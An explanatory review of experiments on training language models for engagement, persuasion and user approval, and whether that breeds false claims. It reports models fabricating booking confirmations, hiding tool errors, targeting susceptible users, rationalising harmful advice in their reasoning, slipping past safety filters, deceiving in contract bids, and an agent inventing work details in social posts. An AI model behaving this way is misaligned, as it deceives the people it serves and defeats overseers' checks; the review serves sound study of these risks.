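Training made the posts more popular with the simulated readers. Qwen trained on comments beat the untrained Qwen in 57.5 percent of comparisons. The "7.5 percent" gain is the difference between that figure and an even 50 percent. Llama's two trained versions won 52.8 and 52.4 percent of their comparisons.

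### What counted as disinformation

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked each post for disinformation by judging only whether it introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that were not in the article. A post could invent a grieving widow or a quotation and still pass if it contained no new numbers, so the experiment did not measure invented emotional stories.

The check can also flag true statements. One article, written when Roger Federer was the world's top tennis player, says the French Open has taken place at Roland Garros since 1928. A post celebrating "more than 80 years" there would have been correct, but the check could flag it because the article doesn't contain that figure.

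The paper's example of disinformation is a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people, according to the article. The untrained model gave no death toll, and the version trained only on winning posts correctly gave 78. The version that also learned from comments gave 80, which is an exaggeration, or perhaps careless rounding, but very different from making up a story.

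El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgments on 20 of the social media posts. The two matched on 18, with one false positive and one false negative from GPT-4o. Such a small sample can't show how accurate the check is when the rates are this low. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate must be far below one in ten, since it flagged under 2 percent of the untrained Qwen's posts in total. But false-alarm rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent would usually look the same in a sample of 20, and the difference matters for a rise of about 3 points.

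### The rates behind the headline

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of readers, whom they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged in each case, averaged over three runs of the check.

| Model | Readers | Untrained | Trained on winning posts | Trained on winning posts and comments |
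|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Qwen | Demographics | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Llama | Demographics | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |

Across 1,024 test articles, the headline increase is from 17 flagged posts to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's fall from 80 to 57 could more easily be chance. The three runs repeated the check but not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if El and Zou retrained the same model.

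The paper reports an average increase of 71.1 percent for readers with biographies. This figure averages four percentage changes, so Qwen's tripling from a very low rate outweighs Llama's decline from a higher one. Averaging the rates gives a much smaller rise, from 4.7 to 5.2 percent of posts.

The reported average increase with demographic readers is 9.2 percent. The rate fell after training in three of the four models, but the average was about 4.3 percent both before and after.

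El and Zou suggest that disinformation may appeal to features such as worldview and life experience, which are in the biographies but not the demographic profiles. But much of the difference between the two audiences comes from the untrained models. Qwen trained with comments scored 4.79 percent with both audiences. Its increase was 188.6 percent with one and 77.4 percent with the other because the untrained Qwen scored 1.66 percent the first time and 2.70 percent the second. The untrained model had not been trained on either audience, so the gap between its two scores is presumably noise. Similarly, Llama's score fell by 28.9 percent with one audience and 3.4 percent with the other, although the trained models' scores were almost identical.

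### Sales pitches and campaign speeches

The same training on two other tasks gave more consistent results. In one, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions. In the other, they wrote short campaign speeches based on the biographies of congressional candidates. As before, simulated customers and voters chose between two texts.

Populist language became more common in all eight comparisons (two models, two training methods and two audiences). GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". For voters with biographies, Qwen's share of speeches with such language rose from 26.7 to 30.0 percent after training on winning speeches. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault"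 on it. This change in tone fits evidence from real platforms that anger attracts attention. The check did not cover whether the charged statements were true.

Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose in all eight comparisons, by an average of 29.1 percent for customers with biographies and 18.0 percent for those with demographic profiles. But the rates were low, and four of the eight increases were smaller than the standard deviation across repeated checks. For Llama trained with comments, the rate rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent with the first audience, about three more pitches in 1,024, and from 2.44 to 3.58 percent with the second.

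One of these pitches, for a Garmin watch case, contains a small fabrication. The untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of, and the version trained on winning pitches praised its "high-quality materials". The version that also learned from comments described "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Customers might well prefer a pitch with this kind of detail, and a model that has no true detail can easily make up a plausible one.

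The election task used the same numbers-only check for disinformation as the social media task. The share of flagged speeches rose by about a quarter on average with biographical voters (from 5.08 to 6.41 percent for Llama), but did not change on average with demographic voters. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the vote gain is Llama's and the disinformation increase is Qwen's. Llama's disinformation increase was slightly larger, at 26.2 percent.

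El and Zou tested only the sales result on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), close to the 55.9 percent it won among simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them.

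This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce text that real people like better, but it doesn't show that people preferred the deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 percent, only about one of the 49 descriptions would have misrepresented anything, so nearly all of the trained model's advantage must have come from honest differences in wording.

### Did the readers' choices cause the increase?

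El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. They did not fine-tune a control model in the same way on randomly chosen posts, which would have removed the readers' influence. If such a model had also gone from 17 flagged posts to about 45, the readers' taste would explain little of the increase.

The size of the increase is one reason to suspect another cause. Under the earlier formula for two drafts and one winner, one round of selection can at most double the frequency of a rare habit. Posts with an invented number started at 1.66 percent, so they could make up at most 3.3 percent of the winning posts, even if they won every time. Both trained versions of Qwen exceeded that, at 3.97 and 4.79 percent.

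By contrast, a modest preference among the voters is enough to explain the increase in Qwen's share of populist speeches from 26.7 to 30.0 percent. Selection alone would produce that increase if populist speeches won 58 percent of the time against other speeches.

The limit of 3.3 percent applies to the posts that the model trained on, and a model doesn't have to copy their mix exactly. Qwen may have learned to include specific details in general, and then done so more often than the winning posts did. If 3 percent of the numbers a model writes are wrong, averaging one number for every two posts will put an error in about 1.5 percent of its posts, and averaging 1.6 numbers per post will put an error in nearly 5 percent. The rate triples even though each number is as reliable as before. The Quetta posts fit this pattern, since the untrained model gave no figures and both trained versions did.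 El and Zou didn't report how many numbers the posts contained, which would have helped to test the idea.

Fine-tuning the model to write lively posts may also have made it less accurate at copying details from the article, whichever posts it trained on. Accuracy may have suffered further in the version that learned from comments, because it also trained on twenty comments for every winning post. Most of its training examples were therefore the opinions of characters who had never seen the article.

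Noise may also have contributed. If the untrained Qwen's true rate was nearer 2.70 percent, the limit would be 5.3 percent, above the 4.79. But posts with invented numbers would still have had to win about 90 percent of the time, which seems too often for readers who couldn't tell they were invented.

Whatever their cause, the extra false numbers can't account for most of Qwen's 7.5-point gain in win rate. After training, an additional 3.1 percent of its posts had invented figures. If all of those posts had won instead of half of them, they would have added only 1.6 points.

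In other tests, too, winning and falsehood did not rise together. After training on winning sales pitches for customers with biographies, Qwen won only 50.1 percent of comparisons with its untrained version, so it had learned almost nothing about pleasing them. Its misrepresentation rate still rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Llama's social media posts, by contrast, became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers.

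El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains in performance and increases in misaligned behavior in eight of ten cases. Each case includes only an untrained model and two trained versions of it, so each correlation is based on at most three data points.

The experiment shows that instructing a model to stay faithful to the facts doesn't keep its error rate fixed during training on popularity. All the models had that instruction, but the reward didn't enforce it, though Llama's error rate fell anyway.

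### A reward that depends only on tone

In reinforcement learning, a more intensive method, a model repeatedly writes something, receives a score and shifts its weights toward whatever scored well. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) used it in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to spread posts through a simulated social network. They simulated readers with a formula rather than role-play.

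Every user in the network has an opinion on a topic, from 0 for strongly against to 1 for strongly in favor. A separate program rates the sentiment of each post on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages with it if the two numbers differ by no more than 0.2, and that user's followers then see it too. A glowing post with a rating of 0.9 thus engages users whose opinion is 0.7 or higher and nobody else. The model's reward is

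√(readability × number of users who engage)

In one set of tests, the model had to complete the phrase "Cats are the most". By default, its completions tended to be positive. In networks where most users had a low opinion of the topic, it learned to write negative posts, and in most of the experiments it came close to the highest engagement the network allowed. It learned fastest where opinions were already favorable and had the most difficulty when its account was in a small community with few connections to the rest of the network.

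After training, this small model beat GPT-4o and a Llama model 35 times its size in networks that weren't mostly positive. But the larger models received the same phrase with no information about the network, so they couldn't adjust for its users' dislike of cats, which makes the comparison less impressive.

The experiment shows clearly that a model can learn to change its tone for engagement. It can't show whether engagement favors falsehood, because a true post and a false one with the same sentiment and readability earn the same reward from the same account. The reward advantage of a false post in the earlier calculations is therefore zero by design.

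The model could still make false claims, since nothing in the reward discouraged them. *Engagement-Driven Content Generation* (2024), a longer, earlier version of the paper, includes some of the model's posts. One states that Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum "is contradicted by the Italian Constitution", although that constitution provides for such referendums. In the simulation, this post engaged 2,233 of 2,894 users, the same number as a real tweet that urged people to vote no. The untrained model might have made the same mistake, and Coppolillo and colleagues didn't count false statements before or after training.

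### Nonsense with a high score

Researchers were training programs to write for attention before today's chatbots. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained one to write sensational headlines in Chinese. They rewarded it using a scorer trained to distinguish headlines with many comments on Tencent News, a large news site, from plain machine-written summaries. The scorer agreed with human judgments of sensationalism 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

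When the program maximized only this score, it produced unnatural phrases. One headline, in translation, read "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". It scored 0.99996 out of 1 for sensationalism, though no reader would mistake it for a sensational headline.

Xu and colleagues fixed this by mixing the reward with imitation of real headlines. The program mostly imitated real headlines that were already sensational and relied more on the reward when they were dull. People judged 60.8 percent of its headlines sensational, compared with 42.6 percent for an ordinary summarizing program and 57.8 percent for the original headlines.

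The program learned familiar tricks such as asking questions, addressing the reader and adding emotional words. For a story about black spots in photos from a Nikon camera, it put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of an accurate summary. It also learned to highlight numbers. The summarizing program wrote that a fund for computer chips in Beijing was ready, while the trained one wrote of "a huge capital sum of 50 billion". Readers can't check whether the 50 billion was real, because the paper prints these headlines without the articles and its tests covered only sensationalism, fluency and the overlap in wording with the original headline.

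The gibberish suggests that an optimizer doesn't necessarily learn to lie convincingly. If the reward model is weak, meaningless text may be an easier way to get a high score than a moving story. Developers notice gibberish and correct it, as Xu and colleagues did, but they are much less likely to correct a fluent false detail.

### Training on real clicks and likes

Meta's developers had a similar problem with AdLlama, the model that suggests wordings for ads. Jiang and colleagues found that after enough training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They decided when to stop by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments.

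The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads, each of which at least 2,000 people had seen. Given two new ads that differed only in wording, it picked the one with the higher click rate about 57 percent of the time. So even with this much data on real clicks, the model was only a weak predictor of which text would do better.

That was still enough to raise clicks. In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected ads. The click rate was roughly 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked its wording.

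This is much stronger evidence that training on engagement works on real audiences than a simulation could provide. But the test measured clicks, views and the number of ads, and did not compare how truthful the two models' suggestions were, so a higher click rate could come from a clearer sentence or from an invented discount.

Advertisers could also restrain the model, because they choose which suggestions to use. If it added a nonexistent half-price sale to a bookstore's ad, the owner would probably reject the suggestion, because customers would come in and ask for the discount.

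The training also took place in a single round, using past ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training, so that it could try new kinds of text and discover trends. The model would then be more like the agent in the original question, because an agent that experiments can learn that a trick works even if no human advertiser has used it.

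Other projects have used real engagement to choose among texts without retraining the model that wrote them. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes an attempt to create content that people on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, would be more likely to click, react to and comment on. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a system in which one model writes several email subject lines and a reward model trained on users' preferences picks the best.

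Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, included the kind of control that El and Zou's experiment lacks. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on the most-liked tenth of a set of real comments about climate videos, and another copy on comments chosen at random. The comments in both sets expressed emotion, so the difference between the two models reflects popularity rather than the presence of emotion.

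They estimated how many likes each generated comment would get by looking up the most similar real comment; they didn't post the generated ones on YouTube. The estimate was 7.25 likes for the model trained on popular comments and 2.20 for the control. The matches were looser for the first model, which makes its estimate less reliable.

Dong and colleagues trained separate models on comments that accepted or denied climate change, though they did not check whether the generated comments were true. The estimate was 3.23 likes for the accepting model and 1.91 for the denying one. A model trained on extreme denial, whose comments tended to have more detail and stronger rhetoric, reached 2.37. The false position seems to have been less popular than the true one with this audience, though more dramatic writing may have narrowed the gap.

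### Larger models and a count of false claims

Most of these experiments used models that were small even for their time. El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. In the social media task, the trained versions' win rates against the untrained model ranged from 1.0 point below an even split to 3.2 points above it. El and Zou reported only win rates for GPT-4o-mini, not how often it invented numbers.

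*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and did count false claims. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents compete for a contract. Each agent has a private profile that lists its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the agents say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the profiles.

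Even when the agents made a single offer and nobody had mentioned deception, between 84 and 94 percent of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. With explicit permission to deceive, every model made more false claims, but this alone didn't persuade the client, and win rates stayed at 12 percent or lower.

After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, with no change to its weights. In the version that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max, a much larger relative of El and Zou's Qwen, raised its win rate from 12 to 56 percent and made more false claims. Ying and colleagues also report that the agents drifted toward deception when they reflected without any guidance about honesty.

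This setting is closer to the photo-sorting agent's problem than a news article is, because a bidder with a poor profile also has little to say that is both true and appealing. Ying and colleagues say that honest strategies could still work, but their opening example is an agent that wins no contracts because of its limited abilities, then starts winning once it deceives, even though its abilities haven't changed. Still, a client awarding a contract is a different audience from people scrolling through a feed, and the false claims were about prices and skills rather than anyone's feelings.

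*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides contrary evidence from simulated customer service. A model talks to a simulated customer about whether the customer is entitled to something, while its instructions give it an incentive to protect the company. Fine-tuning that favored the company did not significantly increase how often the models lied, but training on the most honest of several answers significantly reduced lying. The experiments covered only a few models and a modest number of conversations, so they could have missed a small increase.

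In the same study, models fine-tuned on conversations graded for deception showed no clear increase in how often they lied when they had an incentive to, but the lies they told in other conversations succeeded more often. El and Zou's percentages count false claims, so they would not show whether lies had become more successful.

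## Language models trained to persuade or to please users

Developers can also reward a language model for changing people's minds or for earning their approval. Both resemble a reward for engagement because they depend on how people react to a text, not on whether it is true.

How useful a lie is to a model depends on whether the model is rewarded for engagement, persuasion or approval. People can click on a headline without believing it, and an angry reply counts as engagement even though it usually means the text failed to persuade. A persuaded reader has accepted at least part of an argument, so a model rewarded for persuasion gains more from sounding credible. Approval, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, comes from the person the model is helping. That person may find out that the answer was false, but often only after rating it.

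### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In most conversations, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant to support one of 707 political positions, such as investing in high-speed rail or allowing housing on scrubland in the green belt. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, whose members usually chatted about harmless topics such as cats or office work.

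The researchers also extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages and had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did. In a check on 198 messages, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

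In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. One was fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the model in the conversation wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

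This procedure does not change the weights of the model that writes the replies. Like El and Zou's choice between two drafts, it can only select from what the model already produces, but with twelve drafts it can favor a rare manipulative behavior much more strongly. If 1 percent of drafts contained such a behavior and the reward model always scored those drafts highest, it would appear in about 11 percent of the replies that people saw.

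The table shows how each method changed the results, compared with the same models without it. The open models are two versions of Llama, and the commercial models are from the third experiment.

| Method | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points | +1.15 |
| Fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 points | +4.89 points | +0.42 |
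| Reward model, commercial models | +0.80 points | −0.30 points | +0.32 |

The open models initially had an average effect of 7.3 points, so a gain of 2.32 is substantial. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 5.9 to 9.0 points and caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. These gains came with about two more false claims in every hundred.

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their summary that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. The table only weakly supports this for the commercial models, whose accuracy loss of 0.30 points could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations made them more accurate, and its small effect on persuasion could also be due to chance. Accuracy probably rose because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models were imitating a better-informed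 model. Training a model on examples that succeeded with an audience can therefore make it more accurate if those examples are more accurate than its own output.

### Facts beat stories

In each conversation, the model also received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others produced these effects relative to that one:

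| Instructions | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
| Use any mix of the other strategies | +1.37 points |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 points |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 points |
| Tell personal stories | −0.02 points |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 points |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 points |

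The storytelling instructions practically called for fabrication. The model had to begin with a short, sympathetic story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person". A language model at the start of a conversation has no such acquaintance, so it has to invent one, unless it retells a real story from its training data as if the person had just told it. The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and found that the models mostly followed their assigned strategy. The resulting anecdotes were no more persuasive than what models wrote when told simply to persuade.

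This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model may gain nothing by inventing a personal story. The evidence is limited, though, because participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, and a chatbot's story about somebody it met online is probably less moving than the same story from a person. An agent that posts as a person wouldn't have this disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that stories may work better for human persuaders than for AI.

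The participants were also judging policies, and one person's experience is weak evidence about whether a country should invest in high-speed rail. A sensible listener might enjoy the story and keep the same opinion. People can click "like" on a story without changing their minds, so one that fails to persuade could still be popular.

The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to whether the anecdotes were true, because the checking system compared claims with sources on the web. It could catch a false statistic about rail travel, but it had no way to check what an unnamed person said in a private chat. The experiments therefore measured how well invented stories persuaded people, but not how many the models invented.

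Stories gave human persuaders no clear advantage either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This comparison is weaker than the randomized one because the persuaders chose their own approach and the result combines stories with two other techniques.

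### How more facts led to more errors

Asking the models for facts made them more persuasive and less accurate. The table shows results from the third experiment, first under all other instructions and then under the instruction to give facts.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
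| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* As a model adds claims, it may run out of facts it can recall reliably and start using weaker material.

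The figures for the newer GPT-4o fit this idea. It made about 7 accurate claims per conversation under other instructions and about 17 when told to give facts. But it made roughly 18 more claims in total, so only a little more than half of the additional claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent of those it made under other instructions.

The instructions may also have contributed. The model was told to focus on new information that the listener was unlikely to know, and models probably misremember obscure findings more often than famous ones.

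A model can run out of facts, just as it can run out of true stories, as described earlier. Suppose it knows ten solid facts in favor of a policy, and each claim it makes, true or false, adds 0.3 points of persuasion. Using only the solid facts, it gains 3 points. If it adds ten claims that it half remembers, it gains 6, even if most of those are wrong. True and false claims earn the same reward, but accuracy falls because the model runs out of true claims first.

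The 0.3 in this example is the researchers' estimate of how much persuasion rose with each extra claim when they compared the eight sets of instructions. At that rate, the reward model's 1.15 extra claims per conversation would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained on the open models. Either an extra claim matters much more in a conversation that has few claims, or the reward model also responded to other qualities of a persuasive reply.

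There are other exceptions, which show that making more claims isn't enough to make a model more persuasive. Grok-3 made more claims than any other model in the table but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. In the third experiment, the instruction to show that other people agree led to 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 4 under the simplest instruction, but was 0.9 points less persuasive.

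A change in a commercial model had a larger effect than the researchers' own reward model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions but hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether it rewarded users' reactions more heavily.

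Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the results of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and other methods. In the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall.

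### Does a false claim persuade better than a true one?

AISI warns against concluding from these results that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. A model can become both more persuasive and less accurate even if none of its false claims is especially persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the question by telling the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to give facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to fabricate clearly didn't produce a large gain in persuasion, but it also raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how this model responds to the instruction than of how persuasive a well-chosen lie would be.

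Across all the experiments combined, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

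For political claims of this kind, q, the chance that a false version beats an equally good true one, seems to be close to 50 percent, so selection would neither favor false claims nor remove them. Accuracy then depends on the people who build and run the system, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

These results come from long conversations, but an agent on a social network mostly writes short posts. In the 2026 experiments, AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and a human writing speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. A short post has room for only a few claims, so an agent may have more to gain from making one of them striking or telling a striking story, though these experiments don't cover that case.

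### Raising real donations

The 2026 paper includes an experiment with real money because people can change an opinion in a survey without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

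People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

The AI was instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It wasn't asked to tell stories, but listeners still rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive qualities that the researchers asked about, including how strongly it stirred their emotions. The researchers caution that people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

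Claude could have presented its facts as a story about a particular child, and it could have invented that child. The paper's main text doesn't give a count of stories or an accuracy rate for the donation conversations. The experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade people to give small amounts of money, but it provides no evidence that the AI used invented stories to do so.

The donation result is also relevant to engagement because liking a post or following an account is an action, and what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. The advantage of facts over stories might therefore shrink or disappear if an agent were rewarded for gaining followers.

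### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. This is an early result, mostly with Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the researchers selected the model's best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then trained it to produce more replies like those in the best and fewer like those in the worst. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

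They chose four settings in which they expected ratings to encourage bad behavior:

| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encouraged the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Claimed success, avoided the subject or discouraged the trip |
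| Advice about a risky step, such as starting to smoke | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Left out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

Of the four settings, the booking one is closest to an agent reporting on its own day. The user asks for a ticket, the model tries to book it with a software tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the model mentions the error, the user tends to give a bad rating. After training, the model often fabricated a success, telling the user that the booking had gone through. At other times it left out the failed attempt and asked for more details, as if it had never tried to book anything. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

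The user rates the model within a two-turn conversation, long before arriving at the airport and finding they have no ticket. The loss from exposure, in the earlier condition for when fabrication is advantageous, is therefore zero during training. The photo-sorting agent could face a similar incentive. If its followers preferred posts about things that went smoothly, it would gain by saying the script had run without a crash.

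The lies in the booking setting were practical, and none of the four settings gave the model a reason to invent a moving story. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce false reports, but not that it produces emotional ones.

Bad behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, which is surprising given how little the original model misbehaved. According to the selection formula used earlier, a habit that is almost absent from the drafts should take much longer to become common. But that formula treats a draft as either fabricated or true, and a model can move toward a lie gradually. It might first mention the error briefly, then only hint at it, and finally leave it out. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method was good at detecting which subtle differences between replies raised the reward.

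The same kinds of behavior appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one small model.

### Finding the two percent who are susceptible

Most people who seek help with a drug problem wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Only some gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice.

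Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without descriptions that openly called the users gullible.

If users approve only of the kind of reply they want, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval from 98 percent of them, and a model that gives everyone encouragement earns it from 2 percent. A model that adapts to each user can earn approval from all of them, so training favors adaptation if the model can tell the users apart.

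This makes a low average rate of bad behavior less reassuring. A tester who sampled 100 conversations at random would find about two with susceptible users and might dismiss the bad behavior in them as noise. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy. The scores often barely changed after training, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, they were the same as the original model's.

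An agent that publishes posts has less opportunity to do this, because everyone sees the same text. But it could tailor its replies to individual followers. A recommender system could have a similar effect by showing an invented story mainly to people who have liked such stories before.

Reading a model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training hadn't involved written reasoning. An agent's owner could likewise search its notes for a plan to deceive readers and find only a sincere-sounding wish to move or comfort them.

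### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One was to mix standard examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control.

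The other countermeasure was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those in which the model's behavior seemed harmful, so that the model couldn't learn from them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that judged replies against written principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

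In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about successful bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, which avoided both the bad rating and the filter. This is less blatant than a false confirmation and harder to detect. Similarly, if a filter compared an agent's posts with its log, training could shift the agent from false claims about the script to stories about the owner's family, which can't be checked against the log.

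In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that the filter let through. Removing the worst examples doesn't help much if the mildest ones encourage the same behavior and still earn higher ratings.

### Simulated ratings and real ones

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeated rounds of training with real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who studied real people and found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because training on real users' ratings had led it to flatter them.

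Other later experiments found weaker effects. In the simulated customer service described earlier, fine-tuning that favored the company didn't significantly increase lying. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on real people's changes of opinion lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two points.

Part of the difference is probably that honesty was rarely rewarded in the booking setting. The ticket didn't exist, so an honest report nearly always led to a bad rating, and only deception or evasion could lead to a good one. A model arguing for high-speed rail usually has some true and persuasive points to use before it needs to invent any. An agent that has had an uneventful day and has a target for new followers is more like the booking assistant.

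## AI agents observed on social platforms and in products

In early 2026, someone let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run an account on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and described the results online. This is the most direct observation of the behavior in question, because the owner could compare the posts with what the agent had actually done. At least three didn't match:

| What the agent posted | What the owner reported |
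|---|---|
| It had worked for months on scheduling, routing and similar problems. | Another copy of the model had worked on such a problem for about a day, and this copy had read about it. |
| Its owner had asked it to restructure a program, which meant changing 14 files. | The owner had never asked for this. |
| A background program it had written had been running for three days. | The program had been running for about an hour. |

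The agent made up the 14 files and at least exaggerated the other two claims. It invented ordinary details of a working life rather than moving stories, and these gave it something concrete to post about.

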